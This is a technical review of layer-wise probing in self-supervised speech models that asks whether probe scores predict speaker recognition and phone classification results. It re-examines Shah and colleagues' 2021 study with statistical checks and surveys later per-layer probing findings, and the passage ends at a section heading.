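# Does a representation that probes well predict downstream performance? Speaker recognition and phone classification as checks on probing results

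## What does a layer-wise probe measure, and what counts as downstream performance?

Speech models are neural networks, pre-trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of audio, that turn a recording into a sequence of vectors at each layer. These vectors are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. To find out what information they hold, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from one layer's vectors while leaving the model unchanged. The property might be the pitch of the voice, the speaker's identity or the speech sound at a given instant. Layer-wise probing repeats this on every layer to show how the score changes with depth. The method is still in regular use. For example, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in audio directly, in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable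 Language Model*.

People who build speech technology use pre-trained models for downstream tasks, such as recognising speakers. They might use a probing curve to decide which layer to take speaker information from (layer 5, for example) or which model to prefer. *What all do audio transformer models hear?* (2021), by Shah and colleagues, was an early check on whether probing results can guide such choices. It compared them with results on speaker recognition and phone classification. Whether they are a sound guide depends on what exactly a probe measures and on which of several meanings of "downstream performance" is intended.

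### From a waveform to layers of vectors

A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second contains 160,000 numbers. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that first passes these numbers through seven convolutional blocks. Each block slides a short filter along its input, moving five positions at a time in the first block and two in the others. The step sizes multiply to 320 samples, so the last block outputs one vector every 20 ms, or about 500 vectors for the whole recording. Each vector covers a 25 ms window.

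A transformer then processes the sequence. Its layers use self-attention, which lets the vector at each position take in information from all the other positions. The Base version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 of these layers and 768-dimensional vectors, while the Large version has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors. Each layer outputs a new sequence of the same length, in which $h_{l,t}$ is the vector at layer $l$ and time step $t$. The index $t$ marks a 20 ms step, but in the transformer layers the vector can contain information from anywhere in the recording, including information about the speaker that the sound at that step does not carry.

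HuBERT and WavLM, two later models, keep this layout almost unchanged. *Mockingjay* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead feeds a Mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in a set of frequency bands for each short frame of sound, to 3 or 12 transformer layers without any convolutions. The 12-layer version also stacks three frames into one step. Gemma-4-12B differs even more because it has no separate audio encoder. A single linear projection maps each 40 ms slice of waveform into the 48-layer language model. The terms "layer 6" and "one frame" therefore refer to different things in different models.

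The models also differ in their pre-training. All four dedicated speech models are trained to fill in hidden parts of the input, but their targets differ. wav2vec 2.0 uses a contrastive task, in which the network has to pick the true discretised vector for each masked time step from a set that also contains 100 distractors from the same utterance. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, cluster the frames and train the network to predict the cluster label of each masked frame. They use 100 clusters of standard acoustic features in the first round and 500 clusters of the model's own intermediate vectors in the second. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, also predict cluster labels, but they mix noise or a second voice into some of the inputs and keep the original recording's labels, so the network has to follow the main speaker. Mockingjay is trained to reconstruct spectrogram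 frames. It selects 15% of the frames, blanks out most of these, and minimises the absolute difference between the network's output and the true frames.

The choice of distractors can affect what a probe later finds. If all the distractors come from the same utterance as the true vector, knowing the speaker does not help to tell them apart. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, tested this on contrastive predictive coding, an older method of the same family. They saved 15 checkpoints during training and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the speaker at each. With distractors from many speakers, the speaker error rate fell as the pre-training loss fell (a correlation of 0.76). With distractors from the same utterance, that correlation was −0.07, while the correlation between phone error rate and loss was still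 0.68.

### The definition of a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a formal account that carries over directly to speech. Let $h_l(x)$ be the representation of recording $x$ at layer $l$ and $y$ the label of interest. A probe is a function $g$ from representations to labels. One chooses a restricted family $G$ of such functions and fits the probe by minimising a loss $L$ on $N$ labelled examples:

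$$\hat g_l = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(g(h_l(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Only $g$ changes during this training. The score is the performance of $\hat g_l$ on held-out examples, and the layer-wise curve shows that score for each layer $l$. $G$ is usually the set of linear classifiers, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which Alain and Bengio (2016) applied to image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

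The interpretation of the curve rests on the restriction to $G$. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the label:

$$I(h_{l+1};\, y) \le I(h_l;\, y)$$

With an unlimited family of probes and unlimited data, probe accuracy could only stay level or fall with depth, and the raw waveform would do at least as well as any layer. In a speech model, this applies to the whole sequence, but a single frame's vector can gain information from its neighbours through self-attention. Alain and Bengio found that linear probes did better with depth, which they attribute to the network turning information it already has into a form that is easier to compute with. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal dump of the file. The dump contains more information, but a person who needs to recognise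 the lion and escape can use only the photograph.

A layer-wise probe measures how easily a shallow classifier can extract a type of information from each layer, which *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) calls "accessibility". The result is relative to the family of classifiers and the data used, so a poor score does not show that the information is missing.

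Researchers disagree about how large a probe should be. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes a common concern that a large probe may learn the task by itself, so that a high score reflects the probe more than the representation. Belinkov also reports the opposite view, from Pimentel and colleagues, that anyone who wants the best estimate of how much information a representation contains should use the most complex probe available. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how easily information can be extracted and the second concerns how much is there. Ease of extraction is what matters for layer-wise curves, but a score can be credited to pre-training only after comparison with a baseline, such as the same probe on a randomly initialised network.

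### Why speakers and phones make a contrasting pair

A phone is a single speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat". It typically lasts only a few frames, so a phone probe takes one frame's vector at a time and predicts the label of that frame. A speaker label belongs to the whole utterance. The usual speaker probe therefore first averages the vectors over time,

$$\bar h_l = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{l,t},$$

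and classifies the result. Chung and colleagues did both on the same corpus of read newspaper text, with 42 phone categories and 259 speakers.

Averaging vectors over time suits speaker recognition but not phone classification. In a rough model, each vector is a sum $h_{l,t} = s + c_t$, where $s$ stays the same throughout the recording and $c_t$ changes with the sounds. Over a long enough recording, the average of $c_t$ settles near a similar value whatever the words were, so differences in $s$ stand out. Phone classification depends on how $c_t$ changes over time, and averaging removes those changes. Real vectors may not separate this cleanly. With a linear classifier, averaging the vectors gives the same result as averaging the classifier's raw outputs, because $W\bar h_l + b$ equals the mean of $W h_{l,t} + b$ over all time steps.

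Some researchers probe for the speaker in single frames rather than whole utterances. Chi, Chung and colleagues (2020) did so in *Audio ALBERT* because they wanted to examine individual vectors. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did the same with wav2vec 2.0 in *Beyond Decodability*, and recovered speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the best layer, against 70.3% for phones. As Shen and colleagues point out, the two scores are not on a common scale, and a high score shows only that the information is available, so the gap does not mean that the model encodes speakers more strongly than phones.

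Phone labels require aligning the transcript with the audio in time, which software usually does for large corpora, and a frame can straddle two phones. Rahul and colleagues found that one phone filled at least 80% of the window in only 70.9% of Gemma-4-12B's 40 ms frames. Experimenters can test a phone probe on voices absent from its training data, but a probe that names speakers has no label for a new speaker, so its score measures how well it tells known speakers apart.

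The two tasks also have opposite requirements. Chen and colleagues observe that speaker verification needs a network that captures the voice regardless of the words, whereas speech recognition needs one that discards the voice and keeps the words. The taxonomy in *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (de Seyssel and Dhekane, 2025) puts phone tasks under "linguistic" evaluation and speaker tasks under "indexical" evaluation, which covers stable traits of the person. One vector can serve both purposes, for instance if it encodes the two kinds of information in different directions. Even so, in the 2024 evaluation by Yang and colleagues, CoBERT Base makes fewer phone errors than HuBERT Base (3.08% against 5.40%) but identifies speakers less accurately (72.66% against 81.42%). Such differences make the pair useful as a check on probing, because one task alone cannot show whether a layer suits that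 task or is better at everything.

### Downstream tasks and the SUPERB protocol

Research on speakers and phones mostly uses four downstream tasks.

| Task | What the system has to do | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker identification | Choose the speaker of a recording from a fixed list | Accuracy (higher is better) |
| Speaker verification | Decide whether two recordings come from the same person | Equal error rate, EER (lower is better) |
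| Phone classification | Label each short frame or segment with its speech sound | Accuracy (higher is better) |
| Phone recognition | Produce the sequence of speech sounds in a recording | Phone error rate, PER (lower is better) |

A verification system gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The test speakers may be absent from the training data, which makes verification harder than identification and closer to real authentication. The phone error rate (PER) measures phone recognition. It is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the system's output from the correct sequence, divided by the length of the correct sequence.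 In phone recognition, unlike phone classification, the system isn't given the boundaries between sounds.

The best-known framework for running such tasks is SUPERB, the Speech processing Universal PERformance Benchmark, which Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SUPERB* with ten tasks and later extended to fifteen. De Seyssel and Dhekane count it among the suites that remain widely used. The speech model stays frozen. For each task the experimenter trains only a light network on top, the head, together with one weight per layer. The head receives a weighted sum of the layers,

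$$\tilde h_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha_l\, h_{l,t}, \qquad \alpha_l \ge 0, \quad \sum_{l} \alpha_l = 1.$$

The model is frozen mainly because fine-tuning requires so much hardware. The Large version of wav2vec 2.0 takes four to eight graphics processors to fine-tune for a single task. The weighted sum replaced the earlier practice of using only the last layer, which can be a poor choice. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, switching from the last layer to the weighted sum cut the phone error rate from 28.37% to 5.74% and raised speaker identification accuracy from 45.62% to 75.18%.

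For speaker identification, the head averages $\tilde h_t$ over time and applies a linear classifier. This is nearly the same as a probe. Both fit a simple function to labelled examples on top of a fixed model, and if all the weight $\alpha$ goes to one layer, the SUPERB system is exactly the linear speaker probe for that layer. Yang and colleagues (2021), who designed the benchmark, were aware of the similarity and described the tasks with linear heads, including phone recognition and speaker identification, as a "direct indication" of the quality of the representations. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, call the heads "probing heads".

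A speaker probe and SUPERB speaker identification measure nearly the same thing, so agreement between their scores is weak evidence that probing predicts practical performance. Speaker verification is a more demanding test. Its head is an x-vector network, a deeper model that turns each recording into one compact vector. The system then compares two recordings by the angle between their vectors, often for speakers who were not in the training data. Scores for frozen models also depend on how the experimenter trains the head. In the 2024 evaluation, HuBERT Base identified 81.42% of speakers with the best learning rate and 67.37% with the default.

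### Four claims

When someone says that a model "encodes" speaker identity and will therefore be good for speaker recognition, any of four claims may be at stake:

1. The property is accessible in a given layer.
2. That layer is useful to a head on the frozen model.
3. The model does well at the task after fine-tuning, which changes its own weights.
4. The model itself uses the property to compute its output.

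Information that a probe can read from a layer may not help a downstream head, because the probe and the practical task rarely share the same data and demands. A probe that identifies 259 known speakers might rely partly on their microphones, which would not help verify unfamiliar speakers recorded elsewhere. Chung and colleagues describe their own speaker test as only a sanity check for the presence of speaker information. A head with access to every layer may also get the same information from a neighbouring layer, in which case the layer with the best probe score adds nothing. Conversely, a larger head can extract information from a layer where a linear probe fails.

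Good results on a frozen model do not show how well it will perform after fine-tuning. When Baevski and colleagues fine-tune wav2vec 2.0, they train only a new output layer for the first 10,000 updates and then the transformer as well, which changes the vectors that a probe would have measured. Fine-tuning generally raises scores, but it is an open question by how much and whether the models keep the same ranking. In the Mockingjay experiments, phone classification gained much more from fine-tuning than speaker recognition did, which was not apparent from the frozen results. A linear phone classifier on the frozen 3-layer model beat the one on plain spectrogram features by 11.8 percentage points, and after two epochs of fine-tuning the margin was 35.2. Speaker recognition rose only from 94.54% with the frozen model to 98.05%.

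Success after fine-tuning also does not show that the pre-trained model used the property, since fine-tuning can create a new dependence on it. In wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task, speaker identity does not separate the true vector from distractors spoken by the same person, yet a probe can read it from single frames with 94.5% accuracy. The network may still use speaker identity indirectly, for example to adjust for the voice before identifying the sound, or it may retain the information without using it. Probe scores cannot distinguish these possibilities, so an experimenter has to remove the property from the vectors and measure the effect on the model's own predictions. Belinkov describes one such experiment on a text model, by Elazar and colleagues, in which removing properties with high probe scores did not always affect predictions much.

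## What did the first check with speaker recognition and phone classification find?

The January 2021 version of *What all do audio transformer models hear?* ended with advice on which model and layer to choose for downstream tasks, although the researchers had not yet run any. They added two, speaker recognition and phone classification, in the July 2021 version. Both versions compare wav2vec 2.0 Base with a 12-layer Mockingjay.

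In 2020, Chi and colleagues had already trained speaker and phone classifiers on single layers of a six-layer Mockingjay. Shah and colleagues added a comparison with simpler properties, such as pitch and vowel length. They probed for these first, then tested whether the layers that did well on them also did well on speakers and phones.

### Probing for 46 properties of a recording

Each probe predicts a single number about a whole recording, such as its mean pitch. Shah and colleagues averaged a layer's vectors over time to get $\bar h_l$, and fed the result to a small network with 768 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output:

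$$\hat y = w^\top\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W \bar h_l + b) + c$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $w$ and $c$, about 98,600 numbers in all. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The score is the mean squared error between the prediction and the normalised true value, so lower is better. The hidden layer lets this probe extract a little more than a linear one can.

The 46 features fall into four groups. The nine audio features include total duration, mean pitch, variation in energy, and jitter and shimmer, which measure how much pitch and loudness waver from one cycle of the voice to the next. The fluency features cover speaking rate and pauses. The 14 pronunciation features include the percentage of speech made up of vowels, the variation in vowel duration and the distance between stressed syllables. The text features count nouns, verbs and so on.

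For the main results, the researchers trained the probes on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of read English, and tested them on its clean test set. They repeated the experiment on spontaneous speech from Mozilla's Common Voice and on read speech by four non-native speakers of English.

### What the probes found in each layer

In wav2vec 2.0, the audio features are easiest to read in layers 1 and 2. The loss for mean pitch is 0.0018 in layer 1 and 0.0039 in layer 12. Shah and colleagues describe these features as increasingly diluted with depth, but the loss doesn't rise steadily. Averaged over the nine features, it is 0.0024 in layer 1, 0.0037 in layer 7, 0.0029 in layer 10 and 0.0036 in layer 12. The features are easiest to read in the early layers because the loss already falls from block to block in the convolutional part of the network, so the transformer receives them in a readable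 form.

Pronunciation features probe best in layers 6 to 8 of wav2vec 2.0, but the peak is broad. Excluding the percentage of stressed syllables, whose losses look odd for a reason explained below, the average loss differs by less than 2% between layers 6 and 9 and is about 15% higher in layer 12 than in layer 6. Some fluency features have a much sharper peak. For example, the loss for the average number of syllables per word falls from 0.018 in layer 1 to 0.0065 in layer 8, then rises back to 0.015.

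In Mockingjay, by contrast, both groups are easiest to read from the last layers. The loss for mean pitch is 0.0106 in layer 4 but only 0.0009 in layer 11. The last layers are best for audio features on average, but not for every feature: the loss for total duration rises from 0.0006 in layer 1 to 0.0059 in layer 12. Results for the spectral centroid, the centre of mass of the sound's spectrum, can't be used to compare layers. Its loss is 0.000335 almost everywhere in both models, as one would expect if the probe had only learned to output the average value.

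In the probes, wav2vec 2.0 leads Mockingjay on audio features by 28.59% when each model uses its best layer for each feature, and by 24.53% in the last layer. Mockingjay leads on pronunciation features, by 16.19% with the best layers and 30.4% in the last layer. These leads depend on the type of speech. In the last layer, wav2vec 2.0's lead on audio features is 51.12% for spontaneous speech but only 12.51% for non-native speech, where it also leads on pronunciation features.

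### The two downstream tasks

For speaker recognition, Shah and colleagues used ten speakers from VoxCeleb, a corpus of celebrity interviews, with 50 training clips each. They describe the classifier as a network with layer sizes 756, 512, 256 and 10, trained at a learning rate of 0.01. The 756 is presumably a slip for 768, the width of both models' vectors. For phone classification they used LibriSpeech. In both tasks they compared the best layer, the last layer and a weighted average of all layers as inputs.

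| Model | Input | Speaker recognition | Phone classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer | 91% | 81% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Last layer | 31% | 70% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Weighted average | 87% | 77% |
| Mockingjay | Best layer | 10% | 83% |
| Mockingjay | Last layer | 32% | 83% |
| Mockingjay | Weighted average | 26% | 79% |

"Best" here means best according to the probes. For wav2vec 2.0, the best layer is layer 1 for speaker recognition, based on the audio features, and layer 6 for phone classification, based on the pronunciation features. Shah and colleagues don't name the layer for Mockingjay. They call the results "consistent" with the probing results for both groups of features.

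### Where the results agree with the probes

For wav2vec 2.0, the layers chosen from the probing results also performed well on both tasks. Layer 1, chosen for speaker information, gets 91% of the clips right, compared with 31% for the default choice of the last layer. For phones, using layer 6 gives a gain of 11 points. A weighted average of all the layers comes within four points of the chosen layer in both tasks, so someone without any probing results could have avoided most of the loss in accuracy by using it.

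The probes predicted properties such as pitch and energy on audiobooks, and the result still carried over to identifying speakers in interviews. This agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if the probes had predicted speaker identity.

It is still a coarse test of layer choice. The table contains two layers per task, so it shows that layer 1 beats layer 12 for speakers, and says nothing about whether layer 3 would have done better still. It also has no score for speakers in layer 6 or for phones in layer 1. Without those two numbers, one can't tell whether each task needs its own layer, as the probes suggest, or whether the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 is simply bad for everything and any earlier layer would do. (Later studies that ran both tasks on every layer can separate these.)

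### Mockingjay's best layer scores 10%

With ten speakers and equally many test clips for each, guessing gives 10% accuracy. Mockingjay's supposed best layer for speakers is therefore at chance, 22 points below its last layer. This is the opposite of what the probes predicted, so it is hard to call the result "consistent."

Averaged over the nine audio features, Mockingjay's published probing loss is lowest in layer 11 and only 3% higher in layer 12. If layer 11 is the "best" layer in the table, these losses would predict almost the same speaker accuracy for both layers, yet one worked and the other failed completely.

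A score of exactly 10% would most likely mean that training failed, because a classifier that gives every clip the same name gets that score on a balanced test set.

Training could easily have failed, because the network has more than half a million weights, there were only 500 training clips, and the learning rate was a hundred times that of the probes. If it did, the score is not evidence about the layer. A mislabelled layer or a typing error would also explain the score, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

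Other experiments show that Mockingjay's vectors do contain speaker information. Liu and colleagues recognised 63 LibriSpeech speakers with 96.26% accuracy from the last layer of their 12-layer Mockingjay, and with 96.40% from a weighted sum of all layers. VoxCeleb is harder because Mockingjay learned from audiobooks, while VoxCeleb's interviews come from many rooms and microphones. In the 2021 SUPERB results, Yang and colleagues still reached 32.29% accuracy on more than 1,200 VoxCeleb speakers with a linear head. They tried learning rates from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-7}$ for every combination of model and task. If a larger network scores 10% on ten speakers, the score probably reflects how the network was trained more than it reflects Mockingjay.

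However, Mockingjay does seem weak on this kind of audio. In SUPERB's speaker verification task, its equal error rate is 11.66%, worse than the 6.02% for wav2vec 2.0 Base and the 9.56% for plain spectrogram features. So its low scores in the ten-speaker test may partly reflect a real weakness, even if the drop from 32% to 10% does not.

### The comparison between the two models

The probes put wav2vec 2.0's last layer 24.53% ahead of Mockingjay's on audio features, yet the two last layers recognise speakers equally well, at 31% and 32%. The way the 24.53% arises explains much of this. It is the average, over the nine features $f$, of the relative difference in loss between Mockingjay ($M$) and wav2vec 2.0 ($W$):

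$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f} \frac{L_M(f) - L_W(f)}{L_W(f)} = 0.2453$$

Total duration dominates the sum. Mockingjay's loss on it is 3.4 times that of wav2vec 2.0, a relative difference of 239%. Without duration, the relative difference averages −2% over the other eight features, a tiny lead for Mockingjay. The length of a clip has nothing to do with who is speaking. Mean pitch does vary with the speaker, and Mockingjay's last layer has a third of wav2vec 2.0's loss on it (0.0013 against 0.0039). An average over a group of features can therefore rank the wrong model first for a task that depends on only some of them.

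For phones, the table agrees with the probes that Mockingjay is ahead of wav2vec 2.0, by 83% to 70% in the last layer and 83% to 81% in the best one. But this probing result is also fragile, because the 30.4% average lead on pronunciation features leaves out one of the 14 features, the percentage of stressed syllables. With it included, the same formula puts wav2vec 2.0 ahead by 11%. There may be a good reason to leave it out. The loss on this feature in wav2vec 2.0 drops tenfold between layers 5 and 6 (from 0.0204 to 0.0021) and stays there, which looks more like an error or a change of scale than a property of the network.

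The phone ranking also reverses in SUPERB, where Yang and colleagues report a phone error rate of 70.19% for Mockingjay and 5.74% for wav2vec 2.0 Base. Phone recognition is a different task from phone classification, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, Mockingjay's results on pronunciation probes would have been a very poor reason to choose it for phone recognition.

Mockingjay's identical phone scores for "best" and "last" probably don't test layer choice either. Its average loss on pronunciation features is lowest in layer 12, so the two entries may well come from the same layer.

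### How much 100 test clips can show

The description of the speaker test gives "10 in the test-set", which could mean ten clips in total or ten per speaker. Ten in total would allow only multiples of 10%, which is inconsistent with the reported score of 91%. Ten clips for each of ten speakers, 100 in all, fits the whole-number percentages in the table.

With 100 clips, a score has a sizeable margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it. For an observed accuracy $p$ on $n$ clips, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

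$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.91$ and $n = 100$ the centre is 0.895 and the margin 0.057, so the interval runs from 84% to 95%. The other scores give:

| Speaker accuracy | Where it comes from | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91% | wav2vec 2.0, best layer | 84–95% |
| 87% | wav2vec 2.0, weighted average | 79–92% |
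| 31% | wav2vec 2.0, last layer | 23–41% |
| 32% | Mockingjay, last layer | 24–42% |
| 26% | Mockingjay, weighted average | 18–35% |
| 10% | Mockingjay, best layer | 6–17% |

The gap between layer 1 and the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 is far too large to be chance. So is the gap between Mockingjay's last layer and its "best" one, which means that an unlucky set of test clips doesn't explain the anomaly.

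The difference between 91% for layer 1 and 87% for the weighted average is not statistically significant. Overlapping intervals alone wouldn't prove this, because both inputs were presumably tested on the same clips, and a clip-by-clip comparison is more sensitive. McNemar's test makes that comparison. It uses only the clips on which two systems disagree, and assumes that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either system. In the most favourable case for layer 1, it got four clips right that the weighted average got wrong, and the reverse never happened. The probability of a split this one-sided is $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, which is not significant. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the single best layer to a weighted average. Mockingjay's 32% and wav2vec 2.0's 31% differ by only one clip, which is not significant either. Mockingjay's 32% against 26% would just reach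 significance ($p = 0.03$), but only if all the disagreements went the same way.

The number of test items matters in the same way for phone classification. With 1,000 independent items, the 11-point gap between layer 6 and the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 would be nearly six standard errors, while the two-point gap between the models' best layers would be little more than one. LibriSpeech's test set has hours of speech, so the larger gap is probably not due to chance. However, neighbouring frames of the same recording resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent items.

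These intervals account only for the choice of test clips. The scores could also change with another training run or with ten different speakers, especially if the first ten happened to differ a lot in pitch. If the training and test clips came from the same interviews, the classifier could also have learned to recognise the room or the microphone, which would most benefit an early layer that keeps a lot of acoustic detail.

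### Proxies for speakers and phones

None of the 46 probes predicts who is speaking or which phone is present. Pitch, jitter and shimmer differ between people, but two people can have the same average pitch, and one person's pitch changes with mood. Energy depends on the distance to the microphone. The pronunciation features are even less closely related to phones. The percentage of vowels describes a whole recording, whereas a phone classifier has to tell an "s" from an "f" at a particular moment. A layer could encode the overall proportion of vowels without clearly distinguishing individual sounds, or the reverse.

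Phone accuracy also depends on the number of classes, which Shah and colleagues don't state. Liu and colleagues used 72 classes on LibriSpeech, and a linear classifier on their 12-layer Mockingjay reached about 64%, compared with 83% in the July study. Fewer classes, a larger classifier or differences between the pre-trained models could each explain part of the gap. The 83% is comparable with the other phone scores in the same table, but not with results from other studies.

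Both downstream classifiers are networks trained on frozen vectors, so the experiment doesn't test fine-tuning. Two models and two tasks give four checks on the choice of layer. Of the two checks on Mockingjay, one run failed and the other may compare a layer with itself, so only the wav2vec 2.0 results are evidence that the probes picked good layers.

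## In which layers can speakers and phones be read best?

Since 2021, several groups have probed every layer of the common speech models for speakers and phones directly, rather than for proxies such as pitch. Their results for phones largely agree, with the best layer between 7 and 9 in most 12-layer models. Speakers are usually easiest to read in the first five layers, but in one large model the best layer for speakers is the 19th of 24, and studies of wav2vec 2.0 disagree about its late layers.

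### Phones peak past the middle

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared six trained models and two randomly initialised networks on the same recordings. They trained linear classifiers to predict either the phone or the speaker from single frames of speech by 40 LibriSpeech speakers. They trained the phone classifiers on half of the speakers and tested them on the other half, so accuracy could not depend on having seen the test speakers in training.

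In wav2vec 2.0, phone accuracy peaks in the late middle layers and then drops. The same happens in data2vec, a model that is trained to predict the internal vectors of a slowly updated copy of itself. In HuBERT and WavLM, accuracy stays high through the last layer.

In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained two of these models, HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, from scratch and probed every layer for 38 phones at checkpoints during training. They tested the probes on TIMIT, a corpus with hand-marked phone boundaries, and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare phones the same weight as common ones.

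At the end of training, wav2vec 2.0 scores 0.83 in layer 8, but only 0.72 in layer 11 and 0.69 in layer 12. HuBERT's scores vary much less across layers, with about 0.68 in the first three, 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 in the last two. Using the last layer by default therefore lowers the score far more with wav2vec 2.0 than with HuBERT.

This phone structure comes from training. After 100 updates, the best layer of either model scores only about 0.18. A probe can already find most boundaries between phones at that point, since sudden changes in the sound are enough to locate a boundary, though not to identify the phone. Its F1 for boundaries is 0.65 to 0.68 and later rises only to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.79 in wav2vec 2.0.

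*INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) reports that linear probes for phones do best in layers 7 and 8 of HuBERT and WavLM, and in layer 4 of data2vec. Tanibata and colleagues find the HuBERT peak in layer 9, but the curve is so flat that the difference hardly matters. Data2vec is a real exception to the idea that phones are read best in later layers.

The pattern also holds in other languages. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) tests four wav2vec 2.0 models, pre-trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, on all four languages and on Thai. In almost every combination of model and language, phone accuracy rises, peaks in the middle layers and drops in the last ones. Accuracy for lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, follows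 the same pattern. Models do better on their own pre-training language, but only from about layers 4 to 6 onward, and the advantage is mostly small.

Mohamed and colleagues also looked for a geometric reason why some layers suit a phone probe better than others. They averaged the frames of each phone into one central point, then measured how evenly these points spread over the available directions. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between this evenness and phone accuracy is 0.94. This makes sense because a linear classifier has trouble separating 39 phones if their central points differ along only a few directions.

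In the trained models, the directions that separate phones are nearly perpendicular to those that separate speakers, so both phones and speakers can be read well from the same layer.

### Speakers usually peak early

Gubian and colleagues ran the speaker probes on the same data as the phone probes. They averaged the frames of each phone-length segment and used a linear classifier to identify which of 40 people had spoken it. Accuracy is highest around layers 2 to 4 and lower in layers 5 to 9, where the phone probes do well. Unlike phones and tones, speakers are no easier to recognise when the speech is in the pre-training language. With 10,000 test segments, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point.

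In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged over whole utterances from 20 Mandarin speakers. The models they studied included Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which learned from transcribed audio.

| Model | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy in the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM | 1 of 12 | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| HuBERT | 5 of 12 | 99.5% | 95.3% |
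| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 of 12 | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Whisper | 3 of 6 | 97.5% | 92.0% |

Twenty speakers are easy to tell apart, so these numbers probably understate the differences between layers. On a second Mandarin corpus with 98 speakers, WavLM scores 96.5–97.7% in layers 0 to 4 but 75.7–76.5% in layers 9 to 12. (Layer 0 is the representation before the first transformer layer.) This is a drop of about twenty points, compared with five on the twenty-speaker corpus. The two corpora differ in their recordings, so the number of speakers may not fully explain the larger drop.

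The same problem affects *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech* (2026). Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov probed a 12-layer version of Whisper that they had fine-tuned to transcribe Kazakh. They used 806 clips from 31 speakers and held back a fifth of the clips for testing. Accuracy is close to 100% around layers 2 to 5 and declines slightly in later layers.

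A Friedman test, which compares the layers clip by clip, does find an overall difference ($p = 0.005$). Kendall's $W$ measures how large it is. It is 0 if the clips show no consistent ranking of the layers and 1 if they all rank them identically. For $n$ clips and $k$ layers,

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} \approx \frac{26.7}{161 \times 11} \approx 0.015$$

No two layers differ significantly, and the choice of layer makes almost no difference for this model and these speakers. But nearly every layer gets nearly every clip right, which leaves few clips on which the layers could differ, so a harder test might still reveal differences between them.

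The largest of these studies, *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025), tested how well a probe could identify 1,327 English speakers from the layers of 11 models. The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, applied to vectors averaged over the utterance. In five of the six 12-layer models, accuracy is highest at layer 0, the output of the convolutional blocks before any transformer layer, where it ranges from 76.8% to 83.6% on 23,603 validation clips. The sixth, wav2vec 2.0 Base, peaks in layer 3 at 84.3%.

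Each probe trained for only one pass through the data, in batches of 1,024 clips, or about 208 weight updates. The scores may therefore partly reflect how quickly a probe can learn from a layer. With longer training, some of the peaks at layer 0 might move.

Pitch probing results suggest that the middle layers keep the rise and fall of the voice, which matters for stress and intonation, while the speaker's usual register becomes harder to read. Tanibata and colleagues used one probe to predict pitch in hertz (absolute pitch) and another to predict whether it was high or low for that speaker (relative pitch). Absolute pitch is easiest to read in layer 1 of both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. In HuBERT, the probe explains 89% of its variation in that layer but only about 69% in layer 8. Relative pitch is spread much more evenly across the layers, with a mild peak in the middle, at layer 5 of wav2vec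 2.0 and layer 7 of HuBERT.

*Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) reports a similar decline for other characteristics of the voice. Most of these correlate most strongly with individual directions in layers 1 to 10 of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and more weakly with those in later layers.

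### Late layers that do worse than an untrained network

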